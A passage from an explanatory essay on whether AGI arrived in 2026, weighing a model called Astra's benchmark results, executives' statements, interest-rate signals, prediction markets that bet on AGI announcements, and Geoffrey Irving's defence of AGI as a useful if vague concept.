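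These numbers depend on the version and the setup. Astra scored 42.6%, not 59.3%, in Snorkel AI's results for version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam. None of the figures compares Astra with people doing the same tasks, so they can't show whether it outperformed anyone, but they make it hard to argue that Astra was reliable at most office work.

The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the fluids problem, but it came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra. The proposed solution is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build rather than of Astra's abilities.

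Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in one of the two harnesses, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the test, says that mastering it isn't proof of AGI. It describes the test as a measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills. The foundation's caution weakens the case for treating the result as the arrival of AGI, since a test's designers have an incentive to make it sound important.

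Investors also seem to have been unimpressed. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) describes how some economists look for signs of AGI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If people expected AI to make them much richer soon, they would save less and borrow more, which would push real rates up. A lack of reaction suggests that investors weren't expecting explosive growth. It doesn't show that they doubted Astra's abilities, because weak links could still limit growth.

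### Betting on an announcement

Some prediction markets let traders bet on whether a company will say it has achieved AGI, rather than on whether AGI exists. A contract listed in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* pays out if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI. The announcement has to be explicit, so "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. Traders gave such an announcement a 64% chance before 2029 and 73% before 2031.

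Neither statement in September clearly meets that standard. Brockman gave his personal view, and Huang was talking about another company's model. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that OpenAI did not officially declare AGI and that Brockman was making a claim about history. People may later agree that an era began with Astra, as they might date the smartphone era from a phone that now looks primitive. If so, the claim can't be settled in the year it is made.

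A similar market on Polymarket lets people bet cryptocurrency on whether OpenAI will announce before 2027 that it has achieved AGI. In early June, traders put the chance at 12%, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. Brockman's remarks didn't immediately settle the bet. Four days later, the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still presented the announcement as something for bettors to predict.

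The market relies on several sources and has no rule for when they conflict. Someone proposes an answer, and if others dispute it, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote. In 2025, a similar vote on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit caused an uproar. According to a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, several news organisations described his outfit as a suit and the market first settled on "Yes". The UMA owners then changed the result to "No", with more than $200 million at stake. An ambiguous sentence about AGI could easily cause a similar dispute.

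Precise rules don't remove every problem. A market on when an American government shutdown would end was settled by a notice on an official website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the next day, so people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost their money.

Markets on whether a company will announce AGI exist because an announcement is much easier to check than a level of ability. But their prices are weak evidence of when AI will outperform people. A company might announce AGI early to attract investors, or build it and keep quiet because its lawyers worry about contracts or regulation. The 64% figure could rise if companies became quicker to claim AGI while their models stayed the same.

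### Whether the concept is incoherent

Some critics conclude from disputes like these that AGI is an incoherent concept and that forecasts of it are worthless. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies that a vague destination can still be clear from a distance, and that the disputes start only on arrival. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London knows which way to go and roughly how far it is. As they get close, she and her passenger may disagree about whether they reached London at the ring road, at the first red bus or at Trafalgar Square. Their disagreement wouldn't mean that London doesn't exist, or that they were wrong in Newcastle to say it was still hours away.

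The reply works well against the strongest form of the criticism. In 2012 the experts in Müller and Bostrom's poll could argue about what a typical human was, but the machines of the day could not do most human professions under any reasonable definition. By 2026 the choice of definition could change the answer, as one would expect if AI had come much closer to the threshold.

Disputes over whether AI has reached the threshold don't prove that it is close, because people also claim it has arrived when they have something to sell. Comparing AI's progress to a journey has another weakness, which is that AI's position varies by task. It can be far ahead of people at checking invoices and far behind them at supervising a building site. How close it is to outperforming people in "most business applications" depends on how much each task counts, so two people can disagree about how close AI is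 as well as whether it has reached the threshold.

How precise the threshold needs to be depends on what it is used for. A firm deciding whether to retrain its clerks over the next five years can manage with a rough idea of how far off the threshold is. OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more exact definition, because one of them would start losing money on the day the threshold was reached.
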